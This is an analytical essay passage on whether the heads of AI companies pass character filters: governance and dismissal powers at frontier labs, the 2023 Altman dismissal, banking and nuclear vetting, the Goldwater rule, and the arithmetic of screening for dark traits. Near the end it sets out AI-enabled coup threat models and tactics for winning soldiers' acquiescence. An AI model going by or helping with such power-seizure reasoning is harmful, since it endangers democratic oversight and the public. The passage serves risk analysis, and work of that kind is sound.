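A larger coalition leaves fewer people to rob, so each supporter gains less from backing the loyal candidate. An islander with a weak conscience might accept $1,900 but refuse $11. A completely selfish islander would prefer the loyal candidate in all three cases, and even a majority of the island could agree to rob the rest. Such supporters need to know only whether the candidate will pay them, so they screen for reliability towards themselves rather than benevolence.

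Cruelty to outsiders may also be a warning to supporters. Research on the D factor suggests that people who harm others for gain in one way tend to do so in other ways, so a leader who robs strangers without guilt may also rob his friends once he can do so safely. Zinoviev and Kamenev sided with Stalin against Trotsky, and Stalin later had them executed. Supporters who heed the warning will keep out some callous people purely to protect themselves. The warning is least useful when the cruelty comes from ideology or hatred of a particular group, because a leader with such motives can be entirely dependable towards his own side.

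Most real supporters are not completely selfish, either. They have friends and relatives outside the coalition, and many would refuse to take part in robbery even for $1,900. A coalition whose members care about outsiders can therefore screen for benevolence, but the protection comes from their values, not from the leader's need for support.

What people want in a leader also changes with circumstances. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power*, a 2026 study, describes a trade-off in which followers value warmth more when their group needs to cooperate and dominance more when it is in conflict with outsiders. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues tested the link between conflict and dominance in 25 countries in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (2025). They showed people pairs of faces, one slightly altered to look more dominant,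 and asked which person should lead their country. According to PsyPost's *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen*, 54% of those told to imagine a war chose the dominant face, compared with 42% of those told to imagine peace and 46% of those told to imagine neither.

The shift is modest, and a dominant-looking face is not a sign of cruelty. But the shift suggests that supporters become more willing to accept a hard leader when they feel threatened. The paper *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* points out that groups rally behind their leader against an outside enemy, and that a leader can exaggerate or provoke a threat to strengthen his position.

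## What the heads of AI companies had to get past

The head of an AI company needs the support of co-founders, investors and researchers rather than voters, and these people could in principle reject a founder they distrust. But most of them are looking for something other than good character, and few can dismiss a leader once the company is large.

### From co-founders to regulators

Co-founders are the first to choose the leader, and they often know him better than anyone who comes later. They look for ability, shared aims and someone they can work with. If they lose confidence in him, they can usually leave but not dismiss him. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at or with OpenAI before starting the rival company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, kept his job. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and Elon Musk still controls the company.

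Investors examine a founder most closely before they invest, partly because a fraud would cost them their money. Afterwards, they may have a reason to protect the founder, whose departure could reduce the value of their shares. When many investors compete to fund a company, its founders can also refuse to give them votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the company listed its shares in November 2026, but neither has a vote on general matters. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have another kind of leverage, because their contracts control when it can draw on the financing they have promised. Zinner cautions that this doesn't show any of them has used it to pressure the company.

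The board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Directors care about results, legal trouble and whether the chief executive tells them the truth, but they meet only occasionally and get much of their information from the person they are supposed to judge.

Senior researchers have no vote, but they are hard to replace and can leave at any time. They look for interesting work, computing power and pay, and some also want a leader who takes safety seriously. One resignation rarely threatens a leader, but several hundred at once can. Resignations spread over several years may even make his position more secure. Suppose four of a company's ten senior researchers distrust its head. If three of the four leave and he replaces them with people who want to work for him, only one critic remains.

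Customers mostly care about quality and price. They seldom know how the head of a company treats people, and although they can reduce the company's income, they cannot dismiss anyone.

Courts and regulators act when someone alleges that a person or company broke a particular law, often years after the event. They can occasionally remove a leader. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, accused Musk of misleading investors in a post about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting or denying the charge and stepped down as chairman for at least three years, but remained chief executive.

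Most of the people who know a leader best can't dismiss him. Co-founders and senior researchers see how he behaves under pressure but usually have to choose between putting up with it and leaving. Directors can dismiss him, but a manipulative leader has many chances to control what they hear.

### Who can dismiss the head

**Anthropic** divides power between its founders and a trust. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), filed to list its shares, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. These votes elect three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four and can remove them. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, so the trust's four directors could dismiss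 Dario Amodei even if the other three objected.

Ordinary shareholders have almost no say in this. Someone who bought every share with an ordinary vote would have 49.9% of the votes and could not elect a director the founders opposed. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for shareholders to replace a board.

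How much the trust limits the founders depends on who the trustees are. Existing trustees choose new ones, and the founders helped to choose the original group. In an interview for *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trustees must also fill the board seats they control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one of the four was empty in October 2026. That left the trust with three of the six directors. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would have in a vote on his own job.

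Other people may also be able to override the trustees. When Anthropic set up the trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its rules without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Such a power protects the company from bad trustees but also leaves good trustees with less power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) defends what it calls Anthropic's "kill switch" by pointing to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board guarded the social mission after Unilever bought the company. According to the paper, this arrangement harmed both investors and the mission.

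**OpenAI** has a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, but others can also remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Until the committee steps in, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

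The Foundation and the company have separate boards, but many of the same people sit on both. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors as a check, because many of the Foundation's directors would be voting on themselves. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

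These arrangements may change, because OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June 2026 to list on the stock market, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to list at a good price.

**xAI** now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Under the filing, only the holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls that class. Investors who objected wrote that he could be fired only if he voted against himself, Fortune (2026) reports. Even at founder-controlled companies, boards typically keep the formal authority to remove a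 chief executive, according to the Reuters journalists Wang and Binnie.

Musk asked for less control at Tesla. In early 2024 he wrote that he wanted about 25% of its votes, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

**Meta**'s board could formally dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the board. He holds 60% of the votes, according to the same article, although he owns only about 13% of the company.

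**Google DeepMind** is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose chief executive can replace the head of the lab. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, enough to replace its board. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and continued to run it after Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

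**Chinese companies** also differ widely. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and financed it through his investment fund. Forbes estimated in 2025 that he owned about 84% of it. At Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership nominates most of the directors, and shareholders vote on them. To join the group, a manager normally needs at least five years at the company, a reputation for integrity and the votes of three-quarters of the existing partners. The integrity requirement is one of the few formal rules about character at any of these companies, although the partners may interpret integrity as loyalty to one another.

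The Chinese state can also sideline a business leader, regardless of the company's rules. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. He largely withdrew from public life and later gave up control of Ant. A government with this power may use it against outspoken executives as well as cruel ones.

The table gives the latest arrangements on record.

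| Company | How the head got the job | Who holds the votes | Who can dismiss the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Co-founder; the board dismissed and reinstated him in 2023 | The Foundation appoints the directors | The board |
| Anthropic | Co-founder | Founders have 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects four of seven directors | A majority of the board, which the trust's directors can form alone |
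| Google DeepMind | Google kept the founder as head when it bought the lab | Page and Brin have just over half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's chief executive |
| Meta | Founder | Zuckerberg has about 60% | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Founder | Musk had 85.1% before the listing | In effect, only Musk |
| DeepSeek | Founder | Liang, who owned about 84% in 2025 | In effect, only Liang |
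| Alibaba (Qwen) | The board appointed him | Shareholders, who vote mostly on the Partnership's nominees | The board |

The heads of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek can keep their jobs as long as they want, unless a court or government intervenes. Their researchers can still leave, which may restrain these executives somewhat. OpenAI's board is the only one that has tried to use its power over the head of a frontier AI company.

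### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A majority without those two required all of the other four: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

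The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They ran a non-profit, and OpenAI's investors had no vote on who led the company. But the directors gave the staff and the public no examples of what he had done. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned.

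OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever helped oust Sam Altman as chief executive, then wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman returned four days after the board fired him, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about product safety. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

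Toner gave her own account two months later. Fortune (2024) reports that she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and "in some cases" lied outright. For example, she said the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by citing the review and noting that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

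### What sworn testimony has added

More evidence came out because Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, sued the company in 2024. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo and sent it only to the three outside directors, who had discussed the matter with him and asked for supporting screenshots. He began the memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When a lawyer read this out, Sutskever confirmed that it had been his view, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

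At the trial in 2026, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and had been thinking about removing Altman for at least that long, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. The dismissal was therefore less sudden than it looked. The long preparation also makes it harder to tell why Sutskever changed his mind within days. He may have concluded that he was wrong about Altman, or that the company would collapse without him.

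The jury did not rule on whether the accusations were true, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had asked the court to remove Altman, among other changes to the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In May 2026 the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

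Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had been candid with his board. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, lawyers spent hours questioning witnesses about Altman's integrity, but the legal issue was whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him.

### Whether a filter failed or a coalition chose its leader

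On one reading, the board worked as a filter and other people then overrode it. The directors who voted to dismiss Altman had studied his conduct more closely than most of the staff, and they had the legal authority to judge it. Neither the employees nor Microsoft had seen the memo, because Sutskever had sent it only to the outside directors. Both also had money at stake. The employees expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. On this reading, a leader who loses his board's confidence can survive if enough people would lose a significant amount of money from his removal.

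The opposite reading is that the employees were the real test and Altman passed it. Hundreds of people who worked for him were free to refuse him their support, and Microsoft's offer made leaving unusually easy. They chose to support him against four directors, three of whom did not work at the company. A prime minister backed by such a large majority of her party would have a strong claim to lead it. The directors had also explained so little that the staff had good reason to doubt them.

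The letter is good evidence that Altman had a coalition but weaker evidence about his character. Most of the 770 employees could not have known how he dealt with the board, which was the issue in his dismissal. They had to decide within days, and many probably signed to save the company. Some may have signed because everyone around them was signing. A better test would have given them the memo, Altman's answer to it, and time to read both, though they might still have chosen him.

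The episode is clearer evidence about power. The board had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, but it lost the dispute because it could not run OpenAI without its staff. Any board that wants to dismiss the head of an AI company has to persuade the staff as well as win the vote. In this case the staff's power helped the chief executive, but it could equally have removed one they distrusted, even if the board supported him.

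Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mira Murati, who briefly served as interim chief executive after the dismissal, left that September. Each later started an AI company.

### How banks and nuclear programmes test people

In other industries, regulators have a say in who leads a company, alongside colleagues and shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, several governments tightened their "fit and proper" rules, which require a regulator to be satisfied with the people who run a bank. In the United Kingdom, a bank's new chief executive needs approval before taking the job. Regulators consider the person's honesty, reputation, competence and financial soundness. The bank must check at least once a year that its senior managers are still suitable. The European Central Bank applies similar tests at the largest banks in the euro area and can remove directors who no longer meet them.

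Banking rules also cover owners. In the European Union, anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank has to satisfy the regulator that they are reputable. A comparable rule for AI would matter most at companies like Meta and SpaceX, where a founder's power comes from his shareholder votes as well as his job.

These tests mainly screen out people with a bad record or poor qualifications, so a callous person with good qualifications and no complaints on file would probably pass. The tests sometimes miss bad records and poor qualifications too. British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, and regulators banned him from the industry in 2018 over his personal conduct.

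Still, such rules might have changed what happened at OpenAI. A British bank that dismissed its chief executive for a lack of candour would have to explain the dismissal to the regulator, which could demand the evidence, interview witnesses and refuse to let him return until it was satisfied. The staff could still threaten to leave, but they could not get him reinstated over a weekend. A regulator might also have cleared Altman, and more people would then have had reason to believe the result.

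The United States Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or with large quantities of the material used to make them. Each year they have a supervisor's review, a medical examination and an interview with a psychologist. They take a written psychological test when they join and every three years afterwards, and they are tested at random for drugs and alcohol. Colleagues are expected to report worrying behaviour, and managers can suspend someone's access immediately. Chief executives of AI companies face no comparable screening, though most of the programme is designed to find illness, addiction and instability rather than callousness.

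The programme also has a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, so even someone who has fooled the psychologist needs a partner to misuse it. An AI company could apply the same rule to its most sensitive systems without judging anyone's personality.

The strictest checks apply to subordinates. American officers who handle nuclear weapons have to pass a reliability screening, but the president, who can order a nuclear strike, does not. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

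### Whether AI law tests the person

The main AI laws in force regulate products and companies, not the character of the people in charge. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also requires the staff who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but this does not apply to chief executives. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Chinese rules require companies to register many AI services and test their output.

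A few people face indirect screening under other laws, which weren't written with AI in mind. An American company that wants direct access to classified government work usually has to get a security clearance for its most senior manager. Investigators look at factors such as criminal records, debts, foreign ties and lies on official forms. A company can avoid this by selling through a partner that already has clearance. Securities rules also restrict some private fundraising by companies whose executives have committed certain kinds of fraud.

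If a law tested the character of people who head AI companies, whoever ran the test could use it to keep out political opponents, and a company whose head needed a minister's approval would find it harder to criticise the government. Jack Ma's experience suggests that, without protections, such a test could easily be used to judge loyalty instead. Banking regulators reduce this risk by publishing their criteria and allowing appeals, and some are independent of ministers.

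### Heads of state

People other than company founders may also come to control frontier AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use very advanced AI to seize power. A government could also take control of frontier AI lawfully, by nationalising a company or buying AI systems for its army.

Most heads of state have passed a political filter. An American president has usually won a party's nomination and a national election, often after rivals and journalists spent years looking for reasons to reject them. Congress can impeach a president, voters can refuse a second term, and the Constitution forbids electing anyone president more than twice. A founder who holds most of the votes in his company faces no equivalent filter or checks.

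Leaders with autocratic tendencies have passed political filters, so passing one does not prove that someone is safe to trust with AI. No one has shown that founders who bypassed such a filter have worse characters, either. A better-established difference is that voters who chose a dangerous president can replace him at a scheduled election, while the shareholders and staff of a founder-controlled company may have to wait until the founder decides to leave.

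## What can be said about a named leader

Research on groups of executives cannot establish whether a particular executive has a dark trait. If 4% of a group is high in psychopathy, roughly the share Babiak found among American managers, someone who knows only that a person belongs to the group would be wrong 24 times out of 25 to call that person a psychopath.

The 4% rate comes from managers at seven companies and may not apply to heads of AI companies, among whom nobody has measured it. The same managers scored slightly lower on average than the public, so a writer could use the study to suggest that a given manager is either more or less psychopathic than most people. A firmer claim about a named leader requires evidence about that person.

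### The Goldwater rule

American psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether they may offer such evidence in public. In July 1964, a week after the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president, the publisher Ralph Ginzburg asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit for the office. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (Kroll and Pouncey, 2016) reports that 2,417 replied. Of these, 1,189 thought him unfit, 657 thought him fit and 571 did not know enough to judge. Ginzburg's magazine, *Fact*, put the 1,189 on its cover, although they were just under half of those who replied and fewer than one in ten of those asked.

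*Fact* also printed 38 pages of the psychiatrists' comments. Some called Goldwater paranoid or speculated about how strongly he identified with his mother. Martin-Joy (2017) reports in *Introduction to the Special Section on the Goldwater Rule* that it later emerged that Ginzburg had shaped the results to fit a conclusion he had already reached. Goldwater sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages.

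In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, psychiatrists may discuss mental health in general, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The rule binds only the association's members (*Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent*, Psychiatric News). Psychologists have no identical rule, although in 2016 the president of the American Psychological Association wrote that its ethics code has much the same effect.

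Appelbaum (2017), in *Reflections on the Goldwater Rule*, defends the rule mainly because of the harm that careless opinions do. Goldwater testified that when strangers smiled at him, he never knew whether they were being friendly or smirking about what the psychiatrists had written. People who need treatment may also conclude that psychiatry is unscientific and avoid it. Appelbaum argues that besides matching someone's behaviour to a list of symptoms, a psychiatrist has to know what to ask to rule out other explanations. He considers most diagnoses "essentially worthless" without an examination or a report from a professional who carried one out.

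Kroll and Pouncey reply that psychiatrists often diagnose people they have never met. Insurance companies pay them to review files, and courts ask them for opinions on patients who have died by suicide. Interviews are also flawed, because people present themselves favourably. The Goldwater rule also treats a careful study and a flippant remark alike, and they think it is unethical if it suppresses discussion of a dangerous leader.

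The psychologists Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2018) argue in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule's supporters overlook research on the weaknesses of unstructured interviews and the value of life records and reports from people who know the person. Scott Lilienfeld told Emory University (2017) that an examination is often unnecessary "if you compile other valid sources of information".

The comparison with insurers and courts is weaker than it looks, because their files usually include notes by a clinician who examined the patient. Lilienfeld's argument is stronger, but it helps only those who have the other sources, such as interviews with family or former colleagues. A commentator who has only watched a chief executive's speeches does not have these.

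Exceptions for emergencies are hard to limit. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, publicly described Saddam Hussein's personality before the 1991 Gulf War because he believed that American policy rested on a misreading that could lead to deaths. Appelbaum answers that a rule psychiatrists could ignore whenever they felt strongly would not be a rule, since some people have thought the country's future was at stake in every recent election. MindSite News (2026) reports that 36 psychiatrists and other health professionals temporarily set the rule aside in spring 2026 and issued a statement on President Trump's fitness for office.

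The rule doesn't bind journalists or voters, but most of the reasons for it apply to them too. Their diagnoses carry less authority than a psychiatrist's and are no more likely to be right.

### Judging personality from a distance

Researchers who rate leaders from speeches or biographies often point out that their raters agree with one another. Averaging makes this agreement look especially impressive. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of six raters will correlate with the average of another six at

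(6 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72

which most psychologists would accept as fairly reliable. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next, not those that the raters share.

Comparing distant judgements of a leader with evidence from closer to the person is more informative than comparing them with each other, because two outside views can agree when both reflect the same reputation. The narcissism index, for example, agreed closely with the opinions of securities analysts, who also judged the executives from outside, but only weakly with people's own answers to a narcissism questionnaire.

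The opinions of colleagues and relatives are more informative than a stranger's, and a brief meeting does little to improve a stranger's judgment. Olderbak and colleagues found in 2021 that people were only slightly better than chance at detecting psychopathy on first impression, and worse at detecting the callous kind than the impulsive kind.

Experienced politicians have made the same mistake with far more at stake. Althaus and Baumann recall that Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill noted this error but said he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman also came away believing that Stalin would keep his agreements.

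### What language models can infer from text

Language models now make it easy to estimate the personality of anyone who has published enough text. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes two earlier tests. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts, and the models' estimates correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with the people's own questionnaire answers. Piastra and Catellani got correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from written texts, but the model's stated confidence poorly predicted its accuracy. The review in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reports results from roughly zero to 0.5 in the wider literature.

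As with the study of founders' posts, correlations of this size are too weak to judge one person, and they are especially poor at identifying extreme individuals. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.33 with a questionnaire and both follow a bell curve. Of the people the model places in the top 4% on a trait, only about 14% will also be in the top 4% on the questionnaire, compared with the 4% expected by chance.

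The questionnaires are an imperfect standard. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on transcripts of 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, which is much more revealing material than a chief executive's public remarks. But it judged the models against a ten-item self-report, so a model could get a perfect score by matching people's flattering views of themselves. The tests covered five broad traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, but no dark traits.

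Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Newer ones may extract more from the same text, but they still can't recover what it leaves out. A model may also identify a famous speaker and repeat what journalists have written about him. Its answer would then partly reflect the leader's reputation, while looking like an independent reading of the speech.

### Why conduct is better evidence than publicity

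A behaviour is informative about a trait only if people with the trait do it more often, or less often, than people without it. Most public material does badly by this standard. Suppose that 90% of executives publish a sympathetic letter when they lay people off, whatever their character, because lawyers and communications staff write it. Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 36 of the 40 high scorers and 864 of the other 960 would publish one. The chance that the author of such a letter is high in psychopathy is therefore

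36 ÷ (36 + 864) = 4%

exactly what it was before anyone read the letter.

Now suppose that half of the high scorers, but only 5% of the others, have punished an employee for reporting wrongdoing. That would be 20 high scorers and 48 others, so the chance for someone with this record is

20 ÷ (20 + 48) ≈ 29%

or about seven times the starting figure. The percentages are invented, but they show why one documented act can outweigh a hundred speeches. They also show why even a bad act doesn't justify a diagnosis, since most of the people who did it are not high scorers. Some may have panicked, followed bad advice or worked in a company where everyone behaved that way.

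When the subject controls access, friendly biographies have the same weakness as speeches. Mao had many admirers abroad until at least the 1940s, and Althaus and Baumann suggest that this was partly because Edgar Snow's book *Red Star over China* portrayed him extremely favourably.

Records of conduct also differ in quality. A court's finding after hearing both sides is strong evidence, while a settlement without an admission proves only what the parties agreed to. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, but it can still be mistaken or one-sided. For example, Ilya Sutskever's testimony about Sam Altman shows what he accused Altman of, but doesn't prove that the accusation was true.

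A clean record is less reassuring in a powerful person than in an ordinary one, because employees may be afraid to complain or may have signed agreements not to. Still, a board can directly investigate whether a leader keeps promises or punishes critics. It does not need to know whether psychopathy, narcissism or something else causes the behavior.

### The arithmetic of screening

Testing candidates for dark traits before they gain power could wrongly flag more people than it correctly identifies, even if the test were impressive by the standards of personality research. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 candidates are high in a dark trait, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 32 candidates and wrongly flag 96.

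| | High in the trait | Not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Cleared | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 flagged candidates, or one in four, are high in the trait. False alarms outnumber correct flags because so few candidates have high levels of it. The test also misses eight (one in five) of the 40 candidates who are high in the trait.

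Such a test would still help, because only 0.9% of the candidates it clears would be high in the trait, down from 4% of all candidates. A company with plenty of qualified candidates might accept 96 unfair rejections for that, but it would be fairer to look more closely at the people the test flags. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 26 people who are high in the trait and 10 who are not will fail both, so nearly three-quarters of those who fail twice are high in the trait. But about 14 of the 40 people high in the trait will pass at least one test, and if charm helps people pass both, the second test adds very little.

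The calculation also assumes that people high in the trait answer honestly. If most of them know which answers to give and the test identifies only 20% of them, then 32 of the 896 candidates who pass (3.6%) are high in the trait. That is hardly better than using no test, and those 32 can now cite their result as evidence of good character.

### Measures that cannot be faked

Althaus and Baumann want "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence, by which they mean strongly elevated dark traits. They suggest ratings from former associates and background checks, but a manipulative person may have charmed, bribed or frightened those associates. Brain measurements might be harder to fake. Testers could record electrical activity or blood flow in a candidate's brain while the candidate watches people in pain, and look for signs of pleasure or a lack of distress.

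A test for malevolence is partly meant to make suspicions public. Althaus and Baumann note that many people suspected Hitler, Stalin and Mao of malevolence early on, but the accusation was dangerous to make and easy to dismiss as slander. A trusted test could have given everyone the same evidence at once. Althaus and Baumann compare such testing to vetting for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators may interview a candidate's former spouses, friends and neighbours and read psychiatric records. People accept this intrusion because the stakes are high, and the stakes are higher still for someone who may control very powerful AI.

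Progress so far consists mostly of separate pieces of basic research. Psychologists have studied whether callous people's pupils widen less at distressing images and whether such images make them startle less at a sudden noise. In one study of children aged four to seven, weaker pupil responses to negative images predicted later conduct problems. Some police forces test officers' integrity without their knowledge. Other researchers have written questionnaires that are harder to fake or that target psychopaths with good self-control, but people can still lie on them.

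None of this is a validated test for choosing leaders. Measures that are harder to fake also tend to be less precise, so they produce more false alarms and misses. Scientists also have to train any brain-based detector on known examples. The easiest to find are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them prisoners, who may differ from people who have avoided getting caught. A detector that works on prisoners could therefore fail on the people Althaus and Baumann most want to find.

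The law would also restrict testing. American disability law limits medical examinations of job applicants, and an employer who screened for personality disorders could face lawsuits. A separate 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. But a founder who controls his company's votes has no employer who could demand a test. Investors could ask for one before investing, but a founder with several offers could choose investors who don't ask.

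Screening may be unjust even where it is legal, because it means judging people by traits they did not choose and may never have acted on. A callous surgeon who has treated patients well for 30 years could lose a post to someone with a worse record whose brain scan suggests more empathy. Publicity would add to the stigma, because newspapers would probably report a trait score as a diagnosis, when it is a matter of degree.

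Rivals would have a motive to misuse test results. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. The Soviet Union did something similar when it confined dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, and the *Fact* survey shows that a publisher in a democracy can do it with only a mailing list. In a company, a board faction could demand a test of a chief executive it already wanted to remove, or a competitor could leak an old score. A right of appeal to an independent body would help, but a leak could end a candidate's chances before anyone heard the appeal.

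## The argument that AI removes the filter

Someone who seized power with the help of advanced AI might have a worse character than the rulers of the past. The argument for this has five premises:

1. People at the top of companies are more often high in dark traits than the public.
2. Rulers have needed many willing helpers.
3. Helpers' refusals kept some of the worst candidates out of power.
4. Advanced AI could replace the helpers.
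5. The heads of AI companies did not have to pass an equally strict filter.

If all five are true, the people who could seize power with AI may be worse than past rulers. Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk at the research organisation Forethought, holds a similar view. He writes in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that people vary massively in how moral they are and that the selection effect for taking over "could be very strong".

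### If executives are no worse than other people

The evidence that executives have unusually dark traits is thin, since the best-known figure represents only eight managers, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose that 4% of all adults are high in a dark trait and that a political filter reduced the share among past rulers to 2%. Executives who never passed through the filter would then be twice as likely as those rulers to be high in the trait, even if they were no different from anyone else. *What is malevolence?* argues that even if the people in control of very powerful AI were only as malevolent as the general population, there would still be a real risk that one of them would behave malevolently. About 3% of the people who took the Dark Factor questionnaire on its website gave answers that the essay treats as concerning in someone with that much influence. Those people chose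 to take the test, so the share in the general population could be higher or lower.

### How many helpers a ruler needs

Rulers have needed other people to fight, collect taxes and run the country, but those people were not always willing. Military coups show that a plotter may need few committed supporters. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson explains a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. On this view, the plotters' main task is to convince each soldier that the others have already joined.

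That is why plotters often capture radio stations and announce that they have won. They can also call the senior officers together and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer may conclude that the others really agreed. A tenth of the army can defeat a government this way even if most soldiers prefer the government, because those soldiers don't know how many others feel the same.

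Still, the soldiers and much of the rest of society have to go along with the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Leaders who dismantle a democracy from within also need a cause their supporters can believe in, which makes it hard to grab power too openly. Rulers therefore need the cooperation, if not the enthusiasm, of many people, each of whom has some chance to refuse.

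### Refusals before and after a leader takes power

The claim that refusals kept some of the worst candidates out of power is plausible but hard to test. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all took power despite this filter, and nobody knows how many would-be tyrants it stopped.

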